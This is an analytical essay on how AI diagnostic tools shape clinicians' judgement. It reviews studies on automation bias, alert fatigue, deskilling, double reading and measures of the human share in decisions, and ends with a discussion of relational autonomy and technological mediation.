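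Experience seems to protect clinicians more when an AI raises a false alarm than when it misses an abnormality. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. For the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. An expert can examine a marked blood vessel and recognise a harmless variation. When the program marks nothing, she has no particular place to examine, so her experience helps only if she searches the whole image as thoroughly as she would have alone.

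Warnings about doubtful advice may improve clinicians' decisions. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the ratings were averages of assessments by three other language models, so the physicians became less likely to be misled by one program by relying on more of them, and were no more causally independent of machines.

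### When advice helps, and when clinicians ignore it

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond when a program is wrong. How often clinicians are misled in practice also depends on how often the program is wrong, and errors in half of the recommendations are far more than anyone would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial that measured the harm from a program's ordinary mistakes. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6 per cent), including 12 (0.2 per cent of the total) in which the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the program. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

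A program that seldom errs will mislead few people, however much they trust it, so these figures don't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than radiologists do. The trial tested that program and those pathologists together. The experiments with planted errors are better evidence of how the pathologists would cope with a bad software update.

Advice can also improve a clinician's decisions without replacing her own search. In a 2025 study, 12 radiologists with four to 32 years' screening experience read 150 mammograms with and without AI. They were more accurate with the program, which helped them concentrate on suspicious areas, according to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) gives the sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers caught, as 87.2 per cent in one condition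 and 81.7 per cent in the other, which the researchers considered comparable. Reading time was about the same. A similar mechanism caused harm in the English study, because drawing a reader's eyes to marked areas helps when the marks are in the right places but may hurt when they are not.

Clinicians may also make too little use of a program. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians' diagnoses were largely independent of the program,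 in the causal sense, and those with access probably missed a chance to diagnose more accurately.

Radiological societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand call the rejection of useful advice "algorithmic aversion" in their 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The term suggests that physicians dislike machines, but they could also reject the advice because they failed to ask the right question or ran out of time.

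Clinicians have been ignoring alarms in hospitals for much longer. *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (Weingart and colleagues, 2003) found that physicians at practices in Massachusetts overrode about nine in ten alerts about drug allergies and serious drug interactions. Other physicians who reviewed the alerts considered more than a third of them inappropriate. A high override rate alone is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, because the alerts themselves may be bad.

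Clinicians may learn from bad alarms to ignore good ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, examined the records of more than 100 primary care clinicians. The clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by about 30 per cent for each additional reminder in the same visit, but they did not become steadily less responsive to a new alert over the months. This suggests that clutter and repetition, both of which a hospital can reduce, do more damage than familiarity.

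A doctor who dismisses an alert unread is causally independent of that alert, but not of the earlier alerts that led her to stop reading them. Van Voorst was right to count ignored alarms as an effect of the computer, but they are odd evidence that the decision is a joint one.

Evidence from consultations with real patients is scarcer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study with simulated patients, notes that most randomized trials of language models for diagnosis use fixed written cases. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted specialist consultations. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved PreA, they did hardly better than chance. They also found no significant differences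 in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's material. It is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence about particular decisions. If the chatbot led a few doctors to order an extra scan and a few others to omit one, the two sets of notes could still look alike overall. The trial does suggest that studies using written cases, where the advice is half of the information the clinician has, may exaggerate how much advice influences a clinician who can talk to the patient.

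### Who goes first?

Hospitals can try to protect a clinician's judgement by having her record it before she sees the AI's assessment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 practising veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment at the same time as the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the assessment and could then revise it.

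The radiologists who saw the AI at once agreed with it on 91 per cent of findings, and those who recorded their own answers first agreed on 89 per cent. Overall agreement is a weak measure of the AI's influence, because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one dog and two readers would agree about most of them anyway. A better measure comes from the red triangle that the program put beside every finding it rated at least 60 per cent likely, since findings just below and just above that line are much alike apart from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI at once identified 20 per cent of the findings just below the line and 48 per cent of those just above it. For radiologists who had answered first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. Both groups seem to have responded to the triangle, but those who saw the AI at once responded more.

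Answering first did not clearly make the radiologists more accurate. Those who did so were 90 per cent accurate overall, compared with 91 per cent for the other group and 94 per cent for the AI alone. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they did better than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and worse when it was right (94 against 96). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. But they are consistent with answering first weakening the influence of all advice, good and bad. Whether that helps depends on how good the advice is.

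More worryingly, after committing themselves, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to make the effort of reopening a finished analysis. The participants were given no clinical history and only one image of each dog, and knew that their answers would not affect any treatment, so they may have had less reason than usual to reopen a case.

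Clinicians who commit to an answer first can still change their minds. Chanda's dermatologists also answered first, and they adopted CORA's answer in most of the cases where it could correct them. They had to study CORA's sources before moving on, and they had one question to reconsider at a time, while the veterinary radiologists had 33 findings. The lung radiologists at Urbanside also formed a view first, then often changed it after investigating a mark on the scan. A second look seems useful when clinicians have something to examine and a reason to examine it.

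A later trial by Everett and colleagues compared using a language model for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. The order therefore seems to matter less for average accuracy than for what a hospital can learn afterwards. If the clinician answers first, the hospital has a record of what she thought before the program could affect that day's decision.

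### After the tool is gone

If a clinician has used a program for years, it may influence even a judgement she records before seeing its output. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, name the effects that an ordinary experiment doesn't separate. For example, a doctor who has never used a program might be right about 70 of 100 patients. On her first day with it, she might be right about 80. After a year of regular use, she might be right about 75 with the program and about 65 without it.

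The *immediate effect* is the gain on the first day, 10 patients. The *habituation effect* is what a year of use does to her work with the program, a loss of 5. Together they make up the total effect of having the program for a year rather than not having it:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 5 = 5.

The *skilling effect* compares her unaided work after the year with what it would have been had she never used the program. Here that is 65 against 70, a loss of 5, but the effect can be a gain if the program teaches her something. These distinctions clarify what the radiologist would have decided "without the software", because the immediate effect concerns a doctor who is new to the score, while the skilling effect concerns one who has used it and no longer has it.

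Volunteers who are not clinicians can adopt an AI's mistakes quite quickly. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. Some had help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of image. They tended to repeat its errors, and kept making them after the AI stopped giving suggestions.

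The participants were still learning the task, and they learned it partly from the AI, so the result is more relevant to trainees than to specialists. The young doctors in the Estonian laboratory, who had never done the task without software, were in a similar position. A dermatologist who had judged moles for ten years before first seeing a classifier would have far more experience to help her recognise its mistakes, and the experiments don't show that she would adopt them.

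The best-known evidence of lost skill in practising clinicians comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors detect polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 10.5, to the nearest half point).

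The study was observational, and no comparable group of doctors worked through the same six months without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the rate from before the AI arrived. If the program helps doctors find adenomas, loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain that result, whereas a change in the patients or the workload would explain the lower rates both with and without AI.

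Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors could have kept the skill but searched less attentively on days without the program because they had got used to it. If so, a refresher course would do little, since they would still know what an adenoma looks like, but regular sessions without AI might help. The study doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or were less attentive, so it is best treated as a reason to run a better study.

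Wang and Baiocchi propose a design for doing so. Some clinicians would always have the program and some would never have it, while others would start or stop using it at randomly assigned times. Comparing those who had just lost it with those who had never had it would isolate the skilling effect. Their paper works out the statistics and tests them in simulations, so it doesn't show how large any of these effects is in a hospital. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, 149 of them in medicine, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the tool.

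The omission can make a program look better than it is. Many trials switch the program on for some of a clinician's patients and off for others. After the imaginary doctor's year of use, such a trial would compare 75 with 65 and report a gain of 10, although she is only 5 better off than if she had never used the program. The Polish centres show how this could happen with real patients. In the months after the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without, apparently a benefit of about 3 points. That comparison leaves out the rate at the same centres before they had the program, which was 28.4 per cent.

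## Can the clinician's contribution be separated from the algorithm's?

When a radiologist and a program both flag a nodule as suspicious, the radiologist's agreement adds a good deal of evidence if her errors are statistically independent of the program's, and none if she has copied the program's result.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a prevalence of 10 per cent. An algorithm has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it flags 80 of those 100 patients. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The probability that a flagged patient has the disease is

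80 / (80 + 90) = 47%.

A clinician with the same sensitivity and specificity now assesses the same patients. If her errors are independent of the algorithm's, she flags 80 per cent of the 80 and 10 per cent of the 90, which makes 64 and 9. When both have flagged a patient, the probability of disease is

64 / (64 + 9) = 88%.

Now suppose that she copies the algorithm half the time and otherwise judges independently. Of the 80 patients with the disease, she copies the result for 40 and catches 32 of the other 40, which makes 72. Of the 90 healthy patients, she copies the result for 45 and wrongly flags an average of 4.5 of the other 45, which makes 49.5. The probability falls to

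72 / (72 + 49.5) = 59%.

If she always copies, she flags the same 170 patients as the algorithm, and the probability is 47 per cent again.

| The clinician | Chance of disease if both flag the patient | Patients with the disease whom both miss | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 88% | 4 | 194 |
| Copies half the time | 59% | 12 | 97 |
| Always copies | 47% | 20 | 0 |

Her sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, so a hospital that audited only her accuracy could not tell whether she was copying. It would learn more from her disagreements with the algorithm. Copying makes her agreement less informative. It also makes disagreements rarer, but they remain just as informative because she can disagree only when she has judged for herself. If the algorithm flags a patient and she does not, the chance of disease is about 16 per cent in both the first row and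 the second.

The 88 per cent may be too high even if the clinician has never seen the program's result, because she and the program can both get the same difficult cases wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A clinician can make a similar mistake about her own evidence. Suppose she suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and a program then gives it a high probability because of the same shadow. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she counts the shadow twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

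*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a formula for the expected error of somebody who makes it:

expected error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The three τs are the precisions of her background knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's evidence, and λ is the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. If there is no overlap, the second term is zero and her assumption adds no error. Suppose each τ is 1. Her error is 1/2 without the AI and 1/3 with an AI whose evidence doesn't overlap with hers. If the overlap is complete (λ = 1), her error with the AI is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, so she would have done better without it.

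In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues investigated whether radiologists neglect the overlap. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI program's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists knew that the program used only the X-ray. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged judgement of five specialists.

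The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to them but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and fell when it was uncertain. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent, so they could evidently contribute something the program lacked.

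Extra information should not, on average, harm someone who combines it correctly with what she already has. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted versions of this equation to their answers:

log-odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (her own log-odds).

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's evidence added to her own. In the version of the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the two sources of evidence as independent, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They therefore counted shared evidence as new, but they also gave the AI too little weight overall, which is roughly the reverse of automation bias.

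These mistakes have opposite effects, but they don't reliably cancel out. In the worked example, a clinician who has judged a patient positive starts at 47 per cent. If she used those weights, a positive result from the algorithm would take her to about 61 per cent, however much its errors overlapped with hers. That is far too low if the errors are independent, since the correct figure is then 88 per cent. It is about right if they overlap as in the second row of the table, and much too high if the algorithm's result only repeats what she saw.

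A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the program's can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia, that she thinks a particular shadow is 60 per cent likely to be pneumonia, and that the program gives 30 per cent. If she treated the program's figure as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate, because 30 per cent is well above the usual rate. But the program used the same shadow and produced a lower figure than hers, so she should probably lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the program gave probabilities between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

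The finding about neglect is less secure than the finding that the program did not help on average. It rests on the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays both with and without AI, and Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They also have to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture all the information she took from the image that overlaps with the program's evidence. They considered another explanation, that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards because they fear liability, but the radiologists lowered their estimates when the program was confident that a condition was absent.

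Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. This would keep the two contributions separate. It seems premature as a general rule, since 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI, but their conclusion is a good reason not to assume that a clinician with AI is better than either alone.

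### Why screening programmes use two readers

European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, because one may notice a cancer the other misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results from a Dutch region where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Adding the second reader raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. It also raised the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. For every 10,000 women screened, the second reader found about eight more cancers and recalled about 60 more women.

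Hiding the first reader's decision from the second is called blinding. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined its effect in the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if blinded and in 33.0 per cent if not. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference. Second readers who knew the first decision therefore seem to have been reluctant to dismiss a colleague's suspicion, but no less willing to raise one of their own. In England a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so when both readers chose recall, the woman was usually recalled without anyone else considering her case.

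Where the second reader was blinded, the final recall rate was slightly lower, at 3.96 per cent instead of 4.16, and the difference in cancers found was small enough to be due to chance. Most centres either always or never blinded the second reader, so the lower recall rate may partly reflect other differences between the centres. First readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that used blinding, even though they had no earlier decision to influence them. But Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls at six centres that sometimes blinded the second reader and sometimes did not.

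Blinding prevents the second reader from copying, but it does not make the two readers' errors statistically independent. In Cooper and colleagues' data, the first readers recalled 19,456 of the women who had a blinded second reader. Of these, 3,066 turned out to have cancer, so about 16,400 were false alarms. The second readers agreed with about 11,900 of the recalls. Even if these included all the cancers, the second readers repeated at least 8,900 of the false alarms, more than half. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated only about 4 per cent, their overall recall rate among women in whom nobody found cancer. Presumably some harmless lumps look suspicious to anyone with a radiologist's training.

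A second reader who can choose to see the first opinion may rely on it more if it comes from someone senior. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers in the north-east of Scotland who worked under this arrangement. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. For four of the readers, the rate of agreement with the same partners also changed depending on who read first, which is hard to explain by skill alone. The records do not show when a second reader looked at the first opinion. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but with so few readers it could easily have missed one.

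They expect AI readers to influence human readers in a similar way. Having the radiologist record her opinion first should limit this influence, but it will not prevent errors that she and the program share for other reasons. For example, a program trained on radiologists' past reports may have learned to miss what radiologists miss.

### Patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart

In an emergency department, a physician can examine the patient, while a risk score may use only a few recorded values. To test whether she adds anything, a hospital could look at patients the algorithm cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 100 such patients, 20 of whom later come to harm, and the physician admits 50. If she chose them at random, about ten of the 20 would be among them. If 16 are, she has probably noticed something the algorithm did not use. If she had only followed the algorithm, she would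 have treated all 100 alike. The hospital can make this comparison without knowing what she would have decided without the score.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) developed this idea and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The physicians admitted 86 per cent of the patients, including 99 per cent of those who went on to have an adverse outcome. If they had instead admitted everyone with a score above 1, they would have admitted 80 per cent of the patients, including 98 per cent of those who had an adverse outcome. On these averages, the physicians seem to add little.

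Comparing only patients with identical values on all nine characteristics proved impractical, because 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny. Alur and colleagues therefore used a looser criterion. They count a group S as indistinguishable for a chosen class of algorithms if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Here X is the recorded information, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The condition means that no algorithm in the class is more than negligibly related to the outcome within the group. The researchers chose the class of decision trees with at most three successive questions about a patient, and obtained seven groups. In 724 patients set aside for testing, the physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups, most usefully in one of them.

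However, using the physicians' decisions to refine the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. A real contribution may be hard to detect with this measure in 724 patients. In the imaginary group of 100, the physician admitted half the patients, including 16 of the 20 who were endangered. Predicting a 20 per cent risk for everyone gives an error of 0.160. Predicting 32 per cent for those she admitted and 8 per cent for the rest gives an error of 0.146, which is less than a tenth lower.

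Alur and colleagues conclude that the physicians provide a signal no predictive algorithm could replicate, but their evidence supports this only for short decision trees that use the nine characteristics and the score. A program that read the patient's whole record might find what the physicians found. The physicians' decisions may also have helped produce the outcomes, because one of the adverse outcomes was an urgent procedure in hospital, which only admitted patients can have. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure and that they also counted patients who were sent home and later readmitted. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

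The test can also identify the group of patients for whom a physician's judgement adds most. Under one possible policy, physicians would decide only those cases, and a fixed rule would decide the other 86 per cent. Unnecessary admissions would fall from 77 to about 54 per cent of patients who had no adverse outcome. But the policy would admit only 97.4 per cent of those who needed admission, below the guideline minimum of 99 per cent.

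### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single number for the human share in a decision. Their main example is a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the operator to decide whether to fire, but they intend the measure for decision support in general. For a program that gives a yes-or-no result, it is

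human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Y is the program's result and Z is the final decision. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a decision that is "yes" with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the program's result, so the share is the part of the variation in decisions that the program's results do not account for.

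If a clinician always follows the algorithm, its result determines her decision. H(Z | Y) is 0, and so is her share.

Now suppose that she overrides it at random in one case in ten. Whatever the result, she departs from it with probability 0.1, so H(Z | Y) = 0.469 bits. The algorithm in the worked example flags 17 per cent of patients, so she flags

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 23.6%.

A decision that is "yes" 23.6 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.788 bits, so by this measure she accounts for 0.469 / 0.788 = 0.59 of the decision, which is more than half. Yet her overrides only do harm, since the algorithm alone is right about 890 of the 1,000 patients and she is right about 812.

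So the measure counts noise as contribution. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the combined system and attribute any remaining uncertainty to the human, so if a clinician decides by tossing a coin, the toss counts towards her share. In their weapon example the operator is perfectly rational and never decides at random, yet one who can barely recognise a target may still get a larger share than one who recognises most of them. When human and machine are about equally good at telling targets from other objects, they find that the human share is 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor at it and 40 to 60 per cent if both are good.

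The formula counts noise because it contains no term for the patient's true condition. A better measure of contribution would ask how much of the uncertainty about the disease that remains after the algorithm's result disappears when we learn the clinician's decision. This is close in spirit to Alur and colleagues' test. For the clinicians in the worked example, the two measures give:

| The clinician | Douer and Meyer's share | Remaining uncertainty about the disease that her decision removes |
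|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 0 | 0% |
| Overrides it at random in one case in ten | 0.59 | 0% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 0.63 | 11% |
| Never looks at it | 0.91 | 34% |

The second and third clinicians have nearly the same share, although only the third helps to identify who is ill. The clinician in the last row has a share below 1 even though she makes every decision without the algorithm. This is because she and the algorithm both tend to be right, so its results partly predict her decisions. Douer and Meyer call their measure causal, but it is calculated from how results and decisions vary together, and that doesn't establish what caused the decisions.

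The share also doesn't measure blame. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility, and worry about operators who take the blame for a system they could hardly affect. A low share may help defend such an operator, but it is an average over many cases, so it doesn't settle what she contributed to the one that went wrong. A radiologist who signed every report unread would have a share of zero, and so would a colleague who examined every scan carefully but never found a reason to overrule the program. Hardly anyone would blame the two equally for a missed cancer.

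## Does being shaped by a tool make a decision less the clinician's own?

Influence alone doesn't make a decision less the clinician's own, so if an algorithm does, it must be because of the kind of influence it has. Van Voorst reasons that because computers influence clinicians, the autonomous human decision-maker is an outdated concept. By the same reasoning, a doctor would lose her autonomy by going to medical school, where teachers trained her to notice certain things and she learned the names of diseases from textbooks. She would also lose it by using a stethoscope, which lets her hear sounds she would otherwise miss. Without these influences, she would not be more autonomous, because she couldn't make a diagnosis at all.

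### Autonomy without self-sufficiency

Philosophers usually define autonomy as self-government, or acting on motives, reasons and values that are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many feminists at first distrusted the idea because it seemed to assume a self-sufficient person unaffected by social relationships. Others wanted to keep the idea because it is hard to explain what is wrong with oppression without saying that oppression stops people from governing themselves. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar described the task as rethinking autonomy so that it no longer depended on this picture of the person. Philosophers call the result relational autonomy.

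According to causal versions of the theory, other people help or hinder someone in developing the capacity to govern herself. Jennifer Nedelsky, for instance, writes that relationships with parents, teachers and friends are what enable people to be autonomous. Ji-Young Lee, who reviews these theories, says they are meant to separate the social influences that help our agency from those that hinder it. Van Voorst's argument needs this kind of distinction, because without one a good teacher and a hypnotist would both count as threats.

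On constitutive versions, outside conditions are part of autonomy itself. Susan Brison, for example, thinks a person chooses autonomously only if she has a wide enough range of significant options. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors depart from a risk score but makes them defend every departure to a committee. On a causal view, this rule reduces a doctor's autonomy if it weakens her ability to think critically. On Brison's view, it could reduce her autonomy even if she still thinks clearly, because disagreeing is no longer a real option. Stoljar, in *Autonomy*, contrasts this with guidelines on health research, which list impaired deliberation and lack of information as reasons a person may lack autonomy but omit social causes.

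McLeod and Sherwin (2000), in *Relational Autonomy, Self-Trust, and Health Care for Patients Who Are Oppressed*, connect autonomy with trust in oneself. They write about patients, but the idea also fits junior clinicians. If a program's output contradicts a trainee's judgement every day and is usually correct, she may stop believing what she sees, even when she is right. The young doctor in Jordan who called AI a "silent supervisor" seems to have meant something like this.

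A defender of relational autonomy could also draw on Simondon's view that a person keeps forming through her relations, which implies that she can't become more herself by shedding them. Simondon also thought that an act is moral when it makes further development possible, and immoral when it blocks development in oneself or others. By this standard, a program is a good influence if it teaches a trainee to see more, and a bad one if it leaves her unable to work without it. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from his account of how individuals form. People can keep developing without it being true that they ought to keep every possibility open, and a hospital has good reason to close some off, for example by setting a maximum dose. Relational autonomy also doesn't depend on his theory, since someone who believes that persons are complete and separate can still accept that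 teachers make them more capable.

### Whose standards?

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a preference is someone's own. Harry Frankfurt asks whether the person identifies with it wholeheartedly. But a hypnotist could implant a preference and also make the person identify with it. John Christman therefore asks whether the person would feel alienated from the preference if they reflected on how they came to have it. Paul Benson objects that people can absorb harmful standards too deeply for this test to work. He describes a successful, popular college student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who would probably approve of the standards that make her miserable.

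Similarly, the young doctors in the Estonian laboratory might well have approved of how they came to rely on their software if somebody had explained it to them, but their approval would be little evidence that they could judge a result for themselves.

Benson's own proposal is normative competence, the ability to know the standards that apply in some area of life and to use them in deciding what to do. This suits clinicians better than the tests of endorsement, because a diagnosis is a belief about a patient, not a preference. If a radiologist thinks a nodule is harmless, the important question is whether she can tell good grounds for that opinion from bad ones and would change her mind if the grounds changed. Whether she identifies with the opinion hardly matters. Suppose a software fault lowered the nodule's score from 30 to 3 while the image stayed the same. If her opinion would follow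 the score, it is hers only in the sense that she signs it. If she would look at the nodule and wonder why the score was so low, the score has influenced her judgement without replacing it.

### The scan that creates a choice

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thinks that autonomy is the wrong ideal. In his theory of technological mediation, technologies help shape both how the world appears to people and what kind of people they become in dealing with it. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) applies this theory to the scans that Dutch hospitals offered to all pregnant women.

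An ultrasound image makes an 11-week fetus look the size of a newborn baby and shows it as though it were floating free of its mother's body. Parents who see it this way come to think of it as a separate person. The scan also makes the fetus a patient, because the practitioner measures the thickness of its neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome and, at 20 weeks, looks for defects while abortion is still legal. Seeing the fetus as a person may make parents less willing to end the pregnancy, while learning of a defect may make them more willing.

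Verbeek thinks the scan's most important effect is that it gives the parents a decision to make. The early scan gives only a risk, and to be certain they need amniocentesis, which by his figures causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Refusing the scan is also a choice, and they may have to defend it in a society where nearly everyone accepts the scan. Even a couple who only want to know the due date may find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face.

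Ultrasound therefore influences parents more deeply than advice would, because it determines which question they face. Verbeek concludes that moral intentions belong to people and technologies together. Yet he also says that people can decide how to live with the influence. Parents may use the scan only to learn the due date, use it to prepare for a child who will be ill, have every test, or refuse them all. He calls this freedom an alternative to autonomy and describes it as a relation to the factors that shape us, not as their absence. Defenders of relational autonomy could accept nearly all of this and keep the word "autonomy". His examples also fit badly with his claim about shared intentions, because only the parents choose among the options he lists.

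A risk score can create a choice in the same way. A radiologist who would once have passed over a tiny nodule now has to decide whether to follow it up, because the software has circled it. But she has less of the freedom Verbeek describes than the parents do. They can refuse the scan, but her hospital has probably already decided to run the software on every patient.

### Learning to look at the skin around the mole

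Kudina and de Boer (2021), in *Co-designing diagnosis*, apply Verbeek's theory to machine learning. They also draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation, who thought that nobody can interpret anything without some prior expectation of what it means. Kudina and de Boer call such expectations biases and argue that a diagnosis depends on them. They describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules without knowing that the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla. Most of them (83 per cent) did not notice it, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Presumably the habits of attention that help radiologists find nodules led them to miss the gorilla.

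On this view, a diagnostic program adds expectations that come from its data and design. Kudina and de Boer advise doctors to treat it as a "conversational partner" and compare its biases with their own and their colleagues'. Their example is a group of South Korean hospitals that began using such a system for cancer treatment in 2016. At least five doctors discussed the system's recommendations together as they appeared on a large screen, which made it easier for junior doctors to question senior ones. Kudina and de Boer give no figures on whether these patients did better, but the arrangement seems to give doctors a real opportunity to disagree.

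Calling all expectations "biases" hides the important difference between useful and harmful ones. The expectation that nodules are round helps a radiologist to find them. A program trained mostly on white men, which Kudina and de Boer mention as a common problem, may do badly for young black women, with no benefit to them. Comparing the program with five doctors will expose the error only if the doctors don't share it.

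Their best example comes from research on skin cancer by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues. A program was better than doctors at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, patches caused by chronic sun damage. The researchers worked backwards from its results and found that it used the skin around the patch, where other signs of sun damage appear, while doctors tended to look only at the patch. When the researchers taught trainees to look at the surrounding skin too, their accuracy on these patches rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent.

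The program clearly shaped the trainees' judgement, but the judgement also became more their own. They had a reason to look at the surrounding skin, which they could explain to a patient and use without the computer. Calling this a "conversation" overstates what happened, because the program supplied results and the researchers had to work out what explained them and turn that into something a person could learn.

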